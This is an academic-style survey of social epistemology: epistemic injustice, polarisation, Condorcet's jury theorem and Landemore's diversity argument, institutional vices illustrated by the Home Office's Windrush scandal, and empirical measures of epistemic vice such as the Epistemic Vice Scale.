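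Tanesini accepts Daukas's complaint that philosophers have focused on powerful people. As a result, they have praised self-reliance, which is often not possible for poor or sick people, and overlooked virtues such as social intelligence, the ability to understand how people affect one another.

### Polarisation and civility

Research on polarisation often treats it as a fault that both sides share. A feeling thermometer measures how much each side dislikes the other, but not whether the dislike is justified. William Lloyd Garrison's abolitionist followers and slaveholders would surely have given each other very low ratings in the 1850s, but few people now think they were equally at fault.

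For similar reasons, these philosophers give reason to doubt that civility is the remedy. If listeners consider it rude to mention racism, requiring politeness will protect their ignorance. Martin Luther King complained in 1963 of white moderates who were "more devoted to 'order' than to justice". Philosophers also disagree about whether marginalised people must always answer challenges to their beliefs. According to McKenna and Dunne's *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, Robin McKenna thinks they need not, while Marie van Loon and Anne Meylan think that excusing them could marginalise them further.

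Medina still wants opponents to keep talking to each other. Lowry (2014), in *Medina and Mill on Epistemic Interaction*, quotes his demand that people learn to respond to others "no matter how different from ourselves". He thinks friction between viewpoints can expose what each side has missed. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Hannon and Edenberg quote, similarly wants segregated groups to share what each knows.

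Present-day parties are harder to judge than slaveholders and abolitionists, because each has both powerful and powerless supporters. Fricker's definition requires that speakers get less credibility than they deserve. Some people who believed the 2020 fraud story may be right that educated officials looked down on them, but courts had examined the fraud claims and found little to support them. A laid-off factory worker has a better case if economists ignore what he tells them about his town, however he votes. This approach therefore does not show which party is more at fault in general.

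### Can anyone test these claims?

A critic may suspect that defenders of the theory of active ignorance can explain away any disagreement. They can attribute a white man's disagreement to white ignorance and a Black woman's to internalised oppression. Members of an echo chamber dismiss outsiders in much the same way, because they have learned in advance why outsiders will disagree.

The best answer is to establish that someone is wrong, on evidence other than their disagreement with Mills, before explaining why. Mills's own example of the "good German" who managed to know nothing about the persecution of the Jews meets this standard, because historians have ample independent evidence of what happened.

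Some of the claims can also be tested empirically. The Brooks case alone can't show how the same officers would have treated a distraught white teenager. But researchers can give similar audiences the same statement from speakers of different races. If the audiences believe all the speakers equally, that counts against a claim of prejudice in that setting. Evidence of this kind, from Jost, has already led Engelstad to revise Medina's account.

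Mills's claim that white ignorance helps to preserve white advantage is harder to test. A survey could show that white Americans underestimate the wealth gap between Black and white families, but not that their ignorance helps to maintain it. Researchers would also need to find out whether people who learn the true figure become more willing to support policies that would narrow the gap.

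## Whether democracies can know more than their citizens

When people with power ignore what others know, their society makes worse decisions than it could. Democracy gives those ignored people a vote and a chance to speak. Epistemic democrats, such as Estlund, Anderson and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, value democracy partly because they think it tends to produce good decisions. They can accept that most voters know little about politics. Aristotle compared a crowd's judgement to a feast where many people bring dishes, which can be better than a dinner one person pays for.

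The argument assumes that some decisions are better than others, whatever the majority thinks. Some critics reply that it makes no sense to call a policy true. Wes Siscoe notes in *The Epistemic Aims of Democracy* that epistemic democrats need only an independent standard of success, such as avoiding major harms.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that votes are independent, so that knowing whether one person voted correctly doesn't help you predict whether another did. On these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

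Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.51. In a group of three, the probability that all are right is 0.51³, or about 0.133, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or about 0.382. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.515, hardly better than one voter. Among 1,001 voters, the average margin of correct votes over half is about 10, but chance typically moves the total by about 16, so the wrong side still wins fairly often. Among 10,001 voters, the average margin is about 100 and the typical variation only 50. The margin outgrows the variation because it increases in proportion to the number of voters, while the variation increases only with the square root of that number.

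| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51.5% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.49 | 48.5% | 26% | 2% |

*Chance that the majority is right*

If each voter is slightly less likely than a coin toss to be right, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Caplan's survey suggests that on some economic questions, most people start out wrong. Estlund, whom Hannon and Edenberg quote, points out that nobody could measure voters' average competence without "independent public knowledge of the answer key", but the vote was supposed to supply those answers.

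### Party cues

Independence is even harder to achieve. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, their votes still have common causes, such as news reports. A party leader's endorsement is another.

In one model in the literature, voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose 10,001 voters each copy the same leader one time in ten, and otherwise are right with probability 0.51. Each voter's chance of being right is then about 0.46 (0.9 × 0.51) when the leader is wrong and about 0.56 when the leader is right. With so many voters, the majority almost certainly agrees with the leader in both cases, so it is no more reliable than the leader.

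Rival leaders can cancel each other out. If two parties that disagree have 4,500 followers each, the remaining 1,001 voters decide the result. If those voters are independent, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time instead of 98. But if the parties have 4,800 and 4,200 followers, the larger one needs only 201 of the other 1,001 votes, so it nearly always wins, whether or not it is right.

Voters who learned nothing from one another would be independent, but they would know very little. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence, provided it helps voters more often than it misleads them. Suppose the evidence is helpful 80 per cent of the time and misleading the rest, and each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when it is helpful and 40 per cent when it is misleading. A single voter is then right 56 per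 cent of the time overall. A very large electorate is right 80 per cent of the time, but adding more voters cannot raise that figure, because the majority will almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading. This supports Levy's view that better sources matter more than better reasoners, at least in a country with millions of voters.

### Landemore's argument from diversity

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) bases her argument less on the number of voters than on cognitive diversity, the differences in how people see a problem, look for solutions and make predictions. She draws on work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page.

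The benefit is easiest to see when people only pool their estimates. Suppose a bridge will cost £10 million, and two officials estimate £6 million and £16 million. They are out by £4 million and £6 million, but their average, £11 million, is out by only £1 million. If they had said £14 million and £16 million, each would have been as far out as before, but their average would have been out by £5 million. In general, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Working in millions of pounds, the squared error of the average is 26 − 25 = 1 in the first case and 26 − 1 = 25 in the second.

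Landemore thinks elections can work similarly. If some voters judge a candidate's competence on social issues and others judge her competence on the economy, their mistakes may offset each other. Landemore concedes that prejudices most people share would make majority decisions worse, but thinks large errors and little diversity are unlikely to occur together in a free society with minimally informed voters.

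Landemore argues that when people discuss a problem, diversity matters more than ability. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts that a young man is guilty of murder. He could not have proved his case alone, but the others come to agree with him as they test the evidence against what they know. Since more people usually bring more ways of thinking, she concludes that a larger group will generally do better than a smaller, cleverer one. This reasoning would also favour choosing representatives by lot.

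### Does diversity beat ability?

*Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) points out that Landemore's case rests heavily on Hong and Page's studies. Hong and Page assume that problem-solvers agree about which solutions are better and never make a solution worse. They also assume that no one solver always finds the best solution, but that somebody in the pool can improve any solution that isn't the best. They proved that, for some group sizes, a random group will then outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers.

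Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example, retold here with two committee members. Four policies, A to D, run from worst to best. Anna can only improve A to B and C to D, and Ben can only improve B to C. Anna is the better problem-solver on average, but a committee of ten Annas starting from A would get stuck at B. Anna and Ben together would reach D, because Ben can move them from B to C and Anna can then move them to D.

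Like the committee of Annas, the theorem's group of top performers consists of copies of the single best solver. Romaniega quotes the mathematician Abigail Thompson, who said that the theorem "has no mathematical interest and little content" and showed that it was false as first stated, because Hong and Page had not ruled out solutions of equal value. Romaniega argues that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If the random group is large enough, it includes the best performer, and on the same assumptions it would always reach the best answer unanimously, though no parliament does this. The theorem also implies that a hundred copies of a great mathematician would solve no more problems than one. With assumptions he considers more realistic, Romaniega finds that ability beats diversity. Other authors have defended the theorem, particularly the computer simulations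 that accompany it.

Anna still needs Ben, so the example shows that a less able person who thinks differently can help. But it doesn't show that a random group would beat a panel of experts who also think differently from one another. Landemore replies that on general questions about the public good, nobody can tell in advance who the relevant experts are. This is a good reason to consult widely about what a health service should aim for, but a weaker one for consulting widely about which of two drugs works.

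Politics also lacks the agreement that the theorem assumes. Anna accepts Ben's suggestion because both can see that C is better than B, but voters often disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* criticises Landemore for relying on this "oracle assumption" and offers a model in which diversity helps without it.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

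In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), Anderson prefers the model of the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way for people to investigate their common problems by experiment. She thinks it explains three features of democracy better than the theorems of Condorcet or Hong and Page do: the diversity of citizens, the discussion that goes with voting, and feedback through elections and protests.

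Suppose a council cuts a night bus that few people use. Hospital cleaners know that they now have no way of getting home, but the councillors, who drive, don't know this. This is diversity in Anderson's sense, since the cleaners know something because of their position. Discussion lets them tell the council. If the council doesn't listen, they can protest or vote against the councillors.

Feedback matters most when voters err, because it lets them correct the mistake later. If each voter has a 49 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies, a majority of 1,001 voters will choose the worse one 74 per cent of the time. If voters then have an even chance of noticing and reversing the mistake at each later election, and keep the good policy once they have it, the chance that the bad policy is still in place falls to 37 per cent after one election and about 9 per cent after three.

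This works only if people can see the harm and connect it with the policy. The cleaners know at once why they are walking home, but a worker may never find out that a tariff cost her a job. Elections can also come too late, since voters may end a bad war only after it has done its damage. Landemore cites research linking democracy with the avoidance of famine. That evidence may support Anderson's account better than her own, because a famine is hard to hide and easy to blame on a government.

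### Why obey a mistaken majority?

Majorities will still make mistakes, and everyone has to live with the results. Estlund's epistemic proceduralism is the view that the procedure that produced a law can make it legitimate even if the law is mistaken. Fairness alone is not enough, since tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally. The procedure must also tend to produce correct decisions, and reasonable citizens must be able to recognise that it does.

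A voter on the losing side can therefore accept a law and still think the majority was wrong. But under Condorcet's theorem she would have much less reason to keep her opinion, because if large majorities were right 98 per cent of the time, losing would be strong evidence that she was mistaken.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter objects in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* that even Estlund's theory tends to treat lasting dissent as a sign of error. She thinks continued argument can clarify questions that nobody yet understands well. Estlund could agree and count this as one way democratic procedures improve decisions, but dissent would still be valuable only as a means to correct answers.

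### Does taking part improve the mind?

Democracy might also be good for citizens' minds, apart from its effects on policy. Besides truth, Siscoe's survey considers four goods that democracies may provide: evidence, intellectual virtue, epistemic justice and empathetic understanding (grasping other people's actions from their point of view). Some of these, such as evidence, help a government achieve its aims. Others may be among those aims, for instance if a state exists partly to help its citizens flourish and flourishing includes intellectual virtue.

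Democracy doesn't guarantee any of them. People whose interests the government neglects have a reason to speak up, but they may fear the consequences. Even when citizens have equal votes, they may not get an equal hearing. Empathy can also backfire, according to Cassam, because someone who understands her opponents' outlook and finds it abhorrent may become less willing to listen to them.

Rawls thought political participation develops people's intellectual and moral faculties, and the political theorist Colin Farrelly has defended a similar view. Siscoe (2024), in *Can Voting Make You a Bad Person?*, suggested that the way people vote may instead make them worse. His longer paper, *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* (2026), applies this idea to one virtue, intellectual responsibility. Intellectually responsible people reliably recognise their intellectual obligations and fulfil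 them at least partly because they are obligations. Siscoe thinks voters are obliged not to support a candidate unless they have good reason to believe she would serve the common good at least as well as her rivals.

People acquire virtues by practice, and they practise more readily when good conduct is rewarded. Siscoe compares voting to an online course whose teachers never check whether students used AI to write their essays. Cheating is much easier than honest work, and students who keep cheating become less honest. Responsible voting also takes effort. Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman estimate that the necessary study would take at least 100 hours, while a voter gains almost nothing personally from choosing well. Siscoe concludes that voting in large democracies encourages negligence and carelessness. In a village of 250 people who vote on how to share out water, though,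 everyday experience might teach voters enough to choose responsibly.

Siscoe also uses *Twelve Angry Men*, but as an example of responsibility, since the dissenting juror persuades the others to take the evidence seriously. A juror has more reason than a voter to weigh evidence carefully. The verdict must be unanimous, so any juror can prevent a conviction, and the defendant is in the same courtroom.

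Brennan argues more broadly in *Against Democracy* that political participation tends to make people more biased and more hostile. According to Siscoe's survey, Brennan has since linked democracy with several intellectual vices. He had already argued in *Polluting the Polls* that citizens who would vote badly should abstain. Siscoe agrees that someone who abstains because she knows too little may be acting responsibly, but he leaves open whether voting might foster other virtues, such as humility, and whether public debate might do more good than voting.

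Neither Siscoe nor Brennan has shown that participation changes people's characters. Siscoe's argument is about incentives, and careless voters may have been just as careless before they first voted. Most people also vote too rarely for it to become much of a habit. Brennan can cite the partisanship of well-informed citizens, but as Hannon says, their partisanship often came before their knowledge. A better test would follow similar people over several years, some of whom take up politics during that time, and compare how they handle evidence before and after.

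If Siscoe is right, a democracy could make good decisions while making its citizens worse thinkers. Their errors might cancel out when votes are counted, even as each citizen grew more careless.

### What polarisation does to collective judgement

Polarisation makes it harder for voters' errors to cancel out. After sorting, a party's supporters agree across many issues, and many of them may take their views on tax, immigration and the climate from the same few leaders. When those leaders are wrong, millions of people make the same mistake. A country with two such parties may have few independent voters left to decide between them.

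Dislike between parties also makes diversity less useful. A polarised country may contain many ways of thinking, but someone stuck on a problem won't benefit from them if she never talks to the other party's supporters, or if she rejects their suggestions because of how they vote. In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers accept any improvement, whoever proposes it. Discussion within a party is a poor substitute, because it risks group polarisation.

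Elections give weaker feedback when citizens dispute what happened or who caused it. If the government's supporters blame a recession on the opposition, and the opposition's supporters would have voted against the government anyway, the recession changes few votes. In a close race, a few may be enough. If each party can count on 48 per cent of voters, the remaining 4 per cent can still remove a government that has failed. But the losing side can learn from the result only if it believes the count. Most of Trump's voters did not believe it in 2020, so his defeat gave them no reason to think that other citizens had found fault with his record.

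## Whether institutions can have virtues and vices of their own

Voters can remove a minister, but most of the ministry's civil servants stay on, along with their forms, files and habits. If an inquiry later concludes that "the ministry was closed-minded", this could mean that many of its staff were, in which case replacing them might solve the problem. It could also mean that the ministry would keep ignoring unwelcome advice whoever worked there.

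Summativism is the view that calling a group closed-minded only means that all or enough of its members are. Collectivists think that some traits belong to the group itself, so it can have a trait that few or none of its members have, or lack one that they all have. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2009) defends collectivism, but she grants that some talk about groups is summative, such as "People who buy Swedish cars are safety-conscious", which describes only the individual buyers.

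### When a group differs from its members

Collectivists have two main arguments, both of which *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (Kidd, 2021) illustrates with examples from parliamentary life. The first is that people's roles commit them to things they would reject as private individuals. An MP may accept that the climate is warming but speak and vote for her party's sceptical line, because loyalty and the party whips require it. If all her colleagues do the same, the party rejects climate science although none of its MPs does.

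A summativist could reply that each MP is a sceptic at work, and that the party's scepticism is the sum of theirs. Fricker thinks this kind of reply works for a football team of mild people who each become competitive on the pitch. The MP, however, hasn't become a sceptic. She takes the sceptical position only as a party member, so nobody can describe her commitment without mentioning the party.

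The other argument is that members' traits can cancel out. Suppose six MPs are drafting their party's drugs policy. Each studies a different country with an open mind and comes back wanting a different reform. No reform gets more than one vote, so the old policy stands, just as it would have if nobody had looked abroad. In Fricker's reverse example, the members of a debating society are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so their debates are balanced. She calls this only a "shadow" of fairness, because nobody's concern for fairness produced it. By the same standard, the six MPs' party shows only a shadow of closed-mindedness. The argument from roles is therefore the better basis for praising or blaming a group.

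### An institution's character

In later work, Fricker argues that institutions have an ethos, the counterpart of a person's character. Kidd quotes her description of it as an institution's "collective motivational dispositions and evaluative attitudes". A court with an ethos of justice values fairness, has procedures such as the right to a defence, and usually reaches fair verdicts. An ethos has to be stable, so one careless story in a usually careful newspaper doesn't show that the newspaper has the vice of carelessness.

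Fricker uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment to explain how individuals create an ethos. If two people set out for a walk together and one jumps on a passing bus, she owes the other an explanation. Members of a research team who have agreed to repeat an experiment can likewise rebuke a colleague who skips it. The members needn't all care about thoroughness. Fricker calls members who merely go along with a commitment "passengers" and those who don't even go along with it "stowaways".

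On Fricker's definition, an institution shows an epistemic vice when it is at fault for a lapse in its aims concerning knowledge or in how it carries them out. Kidd imagines two government departments that keep publishing inaccurate, incomplete figures about their own work. The first fails in performance because its computer systems are out of date, nobody collects data systematically and staff have no clear guidelines. The second fails in motive because a newly elected party wants to hide embarrassing results and its underfunding of the department. New software would probably help the first department, but ministers in the second would look for another way to hide the results.

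The first department is less obviously at fault. Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, discusses Fricker's example of a school that never replaces a faulty online homework system. Fricker thinks the school has a vice after ten years of missed chances to fix the problem, even though the teachers' values haven't changed. By this standard, a department that inherited a bad database last month doesn't yet have a vice. In the second department, the vice may at first belong only to a few ministers. It becomes the department's when the staff go along with it.

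Meehan objects that joint commitment requires members to know what they are committing to, while people are often unaware of their bad motives. Fricker had argued in 2009 that people can know what they have agreed to do without seeing it as a vice. She also allows for vices that nobody agreed to. Soldiers on night watch who play cards and nod off are negligent as a group because they never committed to staying alert. Much of what goes wrong in ministries probably resembles this missing commitment more than a shared bad motive.

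### How institutions get worse

Epistemic corruption, as Kidd defines it, occurs when conditions or events damage a character or an ethos by making epistemic vices easier to develop and exercise. He distinguishes five ways this can happen. Suppose a minister asks a government statistics department to hold back a bad figure until after an election. If the department has never done this before, it may acquire a new vice. If it used to do this and had stopped, the request may activate a dormant one. The vice can then propagate to other teams, stabilise so that it outlasts the minister, and intensify, for example from delaying figures to changing them.

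Kidd also lists seven conditions that encourage corruption. An institution may have nobody who sets a good example, or colleagues may mock those who do and force them out. Managers may silence critics or promote people for their vices. They can make honesty harder by warning people not to "rock the boat", and they can rename vices as virtues. For example, when critics called Tony Blair arrogant for centralising power, he said he had "a sense of direction". Finally, official procedures can require bad conduct, for instance by discouraging questions that might have awkward answers.

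Kidd describes the list as a starting point for research and doesn't test it. A charge of corruption also needs evidence that the institution was once better, not only that it is bad now.

### The Home Office and the Windrush generation

The Windrush generation came to Britain from the Caribbean between 1948 and 1973. The Immigration Act 1971 confirmed their right to stay, but the government gave them no documents to prove it and kept no records. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments later built up a "hostile environment" for illegal immigrants, in which employers, landlords and public services checked people's papers. Members of the Windrush generation lost jobs, homes and medical care, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, detained or removed some of them. Nathaniel, who had lived in Britain since the 1950s, went to Jamaica on holiday in the early 2000s, and immigration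 officials refused to let him return. He died there in 2010, unable to afford treatment for prostate cancer.

The home secretary appointed Wendy Williams to find out what had gone wrong. Her *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020) drew on nearly 69,000 official documents, 164 case files, and conversations with 270 people affected by the scandal and about 450 government staff, officials and politicians.

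Some of her findings concern individuals. Some caseworkers demanded several documents for each year an applicant had lived in Britain, which was often more than 40 years, although the department's guidance gave them no reason to. Some of the senior officials and former ministers she interviewed still did not understand the causes of the scandal or the extent of the injustice.

Other findings are harder to reduce to individuals. Under an internal instruction from January 2006, caseworkers were to treat long-settled applicants sensitively and, if papers were missing, to consider evidence such as having married and raised a family in Britain. Yet the impact assessments for the immigration bills of 2013 and 2015 seem to have been based on the assumption that people without the right documents were in the country unlawfully. When officials noticed in 2017 that there might be settled residents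 without papers, they made little attempt to identify them. Williams writes that the department had forgotten this group's history. That could be true even if no individual had forgotten it, since the people who designed the later policy may not have been those who knew the history in 2006.

The way the department organised its work also made mistakes hard to see. Teams worked in "silos", and the people who designed policies were cut off from those who applied them. The department did not record applicants' ethnicity, so even a conscientious official could not have checked whether it was refusing Black Caribbean applicants more often than others.

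Williams comes closest to accusing the department of closed-mindedness when she describes "a cultural resistance to hearing a contrary view to the department's own". Outside organisations warned that the new measures could harm people lawfully in Britain, but ministers and officials were convinced the policy would work. A few stubborn people at the top could explain that, though Williams also found that staff across the department lacked the confidence to raise doubts, which would make many of them passengers in Fricker's sense.

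The change in the Home Office's decisions after the scandal broke is the best evidence against a purely summative explanation. Within days, in April 2018, the department set up a taskforce whose caseworkers asked for less proof and contacted other departments for records themselves. By September 2019 they had given documents to 8,124 people. Williams interviewed caseworkers who were now approving people whose applications they might previously have refused. Their characters are unlikely to have changed so quickly. Public pressure may have made them more careful, but that pressure was also a change in their circumstances.

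There is some evidence of corruption in Kidd's sense. Staff training had become less thorough, the department had become more fragmented, and from 2012 officials scaled back their assessments of how policies would affect equality. But some of the failings were older. In 1987, officials running a registration scheme for such residents did not want their advertising to "stimulate a flood of inquiries".

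Williams did not conclude that the Home Office was institutionally racist in the full sense William Macpherson used in his 1999 report on the Stephen Lawrence case. She found no everyday racial stereotyping, but did find "institutional ignorance and thoughtlessness" about race and about the Windrush generation's history. Because she did not examine how the department treated other applicants, she could not say whether it treated this group worse. The department was also not the only cause, as the Institute for Government argues in *The Windrush scandal was a failure of law, policy, politics and bureaucracy*.

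The Home Office dismissed the warnings it received, whereas Britain's pandemic planners heard too few. Britain had planned mainly for an influenza pandemic, and Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in her first report, in July 2024, that "groupthink" had often undermined expert advice. Advisers had too little freedom to disagree, and outsiders seldom challenged them.

### Vices in employees' reviews

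Inquiries examine one disaster at a time. To find out which vices are common, Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, analysed 1.3 million employee reviews of 868 US companies, posted on the website Glassdoor between 2008 and 2020.

Meyer adapted the method by which psychologists identified the "big five" personality traits. He and two colleagues went through the 960 most common adjectives in the reviews and picked out 82 that criticise how an organisation handles information. To each he added the five words that reviewers used most similarly, and then counted how often each set of words appeared in complaints about each company. He used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which sets rose and fell together across companies. For example, companies that employees often called "chaotic" were usually also called "disorganized". Meyer removed words that fitted no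 group or more than one, which left 31 sets in six groups.

| Vice | Typical words | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | inept, clueless | People lack the ability to do their jobs well |
| Unreliability | chaotic, disorganized | There is no dependable way to produce, share or store knowledge |
| Fragmentation | bureaucratic, hierarchical | Layers and divisions stop knowledge from spreading |
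| Ambiguity | vague, contradictory | Roles and instructions are unclear or conflict |
| Complexity | convoluted, confusing | Processes are too complicated |
| Dishonesty | manipulative, deceptive | The organisation tends to lie or mislead |

Employees mostly blamed people, often managers, for incompetence, ambiguity and dishonesty, and systems and structures for the other three. Meyer argues that fragmentation and complexity can belong only to collectives, since a single person has no departments that fail to communicate with each other.

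Several vices that philosophers discuss, including epistemic insouciance, did not emerge as separate groups. These vices may be rare in companies, or employees may fail to notice vices they share. The method would also miss prejudice against some employees if that prejudice varied more within companies than between them.

Meyer suggests studying government agencies next. His categories seem to fit them, since Williams's "silos" are a case of fragmentation and she found that even the Home Office's experts struggled with the complexity of immigration law. The method requires many similar organisations to compare, so it would suit local councils better than ministries, of which any country has only a few. Researchers would also have to reconsider which words to use, because "political" is associated with "bureaucratic" in Meyer's data but may just describe the job in a ministry.

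Staff reviews might still have missed the Windrush scandal. A caseworker who saw nothing odd in asking for 40 years of paperwork would not have complained about it, but applicants would have. Meyer recommends using outsiders' views to find vices that insiders overlook. Public bodies could get these views from complaints, appeals and ombudsmen's reports.

### Does blaming the institution let people off?

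Some critics will say that a ministry has no mind, so calling it closed-minded is only a metaphor. Fricker replies that a group can have traits of its own simply because its members pool their efforts. If four soldiers on watch each face a different way, the group can see in every direction although no single soldier can. But she concedes that rules and procedures can't be vicious by themselves, because they don't act. In her view, an institution has virtues and vices only through the people who carry out its procedures.

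The more practical worry is that people will blame the institution to avoid responsibility themselves. In April 2018 Amber Rudd criticised the Home Office, which she had run as home secretary for almost two years, saying that it "sometimes loses sight of the individual".

Meehan answers that holding an institution responsible does not excuse its members, since both can be at fault. Fricker's distinctions also help to divide the blame among members. Those who lead a group into a vice deserve more blame than the passengers who go along with it, and stowaways, who refuse to go along, deserve none. In Rudd's case, Williams points out that the home secretary answers to Parliament for everything the department does.

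These replies show that blaming an institution need not excuse its members, but an inquiry into an institution may never find out which of them led and which followed. To encourage staff to take part, Williams told them that she did not intend to "name and shame". She also did not question caseworkers about their reasons for each decision. She learned a great deal about the department, but her review can't settle how much blame each official deserves.

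### Designing for virtue

If institutions can have virtues, good design can produce them even with unremarkable staff. Fricker imagines an appointments committee with effective rules for equal opportunity. Its members find the rules laborious but go along with them in the right spirit. She thinks it would be "churlish" to deny that the committee has a virtue if it reliably treats candidates fairly.

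Boudewijn de Bruin and Barend de Rooij, whose account Meyer summarises, think a virtuous organisation supports good conduct, has remedies against vice and selects people with the virtues their jobs require. Many of Williams's 30 recommendations fit the first two criteria. She wanted officials to research the history of immigration law before proposing new laws, which would improve the department's institutional memory. She also wanted them to offer ministers a range of options instead of a choice between one plan and nothing. To make criticism harder to ignore, she proposed appointing a commissioner to speak up for migrants and requiring ministers to publish their reasons whenever they rejected the immigration inspector's advice.

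Kidd adds transparency and truthfulness. A department that openly reports its failures may keep the public's trust in its sincerity, even if people think less of its competence. Lisa Herzog, a political philosopher, looks beyond single departments to what she calls epistemic infrastructures, such as schools that teach democratic practices and media that report even-handedly. She regards them as public goods that democracies need to provide, although private suppliers can contribute some. She warns that neglecting them makes democracies vulnerable to populism and to technocracy, in which unelected experts make decisions that belong to the people's representatives.

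Design features do little if nobody uses them. The Home Office already had the sensible instruction of 2006 and an inspector whose recommendations it had not sufficiently addressed. History and Policy's *At “tipping point”* reports that Williams's follow-up report found the department had retrained some staff but was still failing to learn from its mistakes. Slaven's *How will lessons from Windrush be learned* had predicted this in 2020, arguing that a change of values at the Home Office would not serve the government's policy. In January 2023 the home secretary, Suella Braverman, dropped the plans for a migrants' commissioner and stronger inspection powers. If Slaven is right, officials could not have reformed the department's ethos by themselves, because that ethos suited the ministers they worked for.

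## Do measured vices predict what citizens believe?

Meyer looked for the vices of companies in what their employees wrote about them. Two years earlier, he and two colleagues had tried to measure the vices of individuals by asking people about themselves. Explaining political error by character requires a measure of this kind. If people believed the 2020 fraud story because they were dogmatic or careless, researchers should be able to measure those traits and find that people who have more of them hold more false beliefs. To count as part of someone's character, the traits should also last over time and show up in different situations.

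### The Epistemic Vice Scale

Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021), in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, started with 80 statements about five vices: closed-mindedness, sloppiness with evidence, obstinacy, apathy about learning, and diffidence, which here means avoiding embarrassment even if it means staying ignorant. Six experts in philosophy or psychology rated the statements. The researchers then dropped 40, added 15 and revised most of the others. Twenty people who did not know the academic literature judged whether each of the resulting 55 statements was clear and fitted its vice. After a pilot study, 40 remained.

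In the first main study, 799 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated how far they agreed with each of the 40 statements. Using factor analysis and a check on how informative each statement was, the researchers cut the list to ten, which fell into two groups instead of five. Four statements, such as "I do not much enjoy gaining knowledge", measure indifference to truth. The other six, such as "I often have strong opinions about issues I don't know much about", measure rigidity.

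Indifference is close to what Cassam calls epistemic insouciance, and rigidity is close to dogmatism. But the scale doesn't cover gullibility, one of the vices that writers most often attribute to conspiracy theorists.

### What the scale predicts

The second study, in May 2020, used 998 people from the same website. Men and graduates were overrepresented: 63 per cent were men, and 68 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 32 per cent of the US population. Participants judged five conspiracy theories, for example that Barack Obama's birth certificate was fake, and ten myths about Covid-19, for example that pepper in meals prevents it. They also rated the credibility of four fake news articles about the pandemic.

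People with higher vice scores were much more likely to believe myths about Covid-19. Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021), in *Epistemic vice predicts acceptance of Covid-19 misinformation*, report a correlation of 0.76 (the maximum is 1). Of the 751 people who scored 3 or less out of 5 for vice, 89 per cent endorsed at most one myth, while 80 per cent of the 78 who scored above 4 endorsed five or more. Party affiliation correlated less than a third as strongly with belief in the myths.

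Vice scores might only measure what older questionnaires already do, so the researchers first predicted people's beliefs from everything else they had recorded, including age, income, party, religion, personality, dogmatism and trust in experts, and then added the scores for the two vices.

| Belief | Variation explained by all other measures | Added by the two vices | Effect of indifference | Effect of rigidity |
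|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 misinformation | 60% | 9 points | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Fake news articles | 64% | 5 points | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Conspiracy theories | 59% | 3 points | 0.20 | 0.12 |

*The last two columns give the change in belief, in standard deviations, when a vice rises by one standard deviation and the other measures stay the same.*

The additions look small partly because the researchers controlled for dogmatism, which is itself an epistemic vice, and so removed part of the effect attributed to character. When they controlled only for education, age, gender, income, marital status and ethnicity, the two vices added 34 points for Covid-19 misinformation, 32 for fake news and 25 for conspiracy theories.

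### A habit of agreeing

Agreeing with any of the ten statements in the scale counts as a sign of vice, and agreeing with the myths and conspiracy theories counts as error. Someone who tends to agree with any statement on a questionnaire will therefore score high on both, even if she is neither rigid nor indifferent. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence bias.

Meyer and colleagues knew about the problem and had reversed the wording of half their 40 candidate statements, so that disagreeing with a statement such as "I enjoy gaining knowledge" was the sign of vice. When they analysed all the statements together, these grouped by the direction of their wording rather than by the vice they described. The statements on which agreement meant vice correlated with conspiracy beliefs at 0.64, and the reversed ones at only 0.22. The researchers took the gap as a sign of response bias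 and dropped the reversed statements. Careless readers can miss that a statement is reversed, which is a reason not to mix the two kinds. But the higher correlation is a poor reason for preferring the statements they kept, because a habit of agreeing would also have produced it.

An invented example shows how large the effect of acquiescence could be. Suppose nine people in ten answer both questionnaires honestly. They average 2 out of 5 on each, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and their vice scores are unrelated to their beliefs. The rest agree with nearly everything and score 4.5 on both. Over the whole sample, vice and false belief would correlate at about 0.56. If the vice questionnaire used only reversed statements, those who agree with nearly everything would score 1.5 for vice, and the correlation would be about −0.16. Acquiescence can therefore make statements that describe the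 vice look too predictive and reversed statements not predictive enough. The true correlation with conspiracy beliefs probably lies between 0.22 and 0.64.

The researchers did check the quality of the answers. About 90 per cent of participants agreed with two true statements about Covid-19, one of which was that older people are more likely to die of it. This suggests that few people answered at random, but people who tend to agree with any statement would have passed too. A better check was the false statement that the United States gained independence in 1912. The average response was 1.7 out of 5, so most people rejected it. Repeating the analysis without those who accepted it would show how much of the correlation depends on them.

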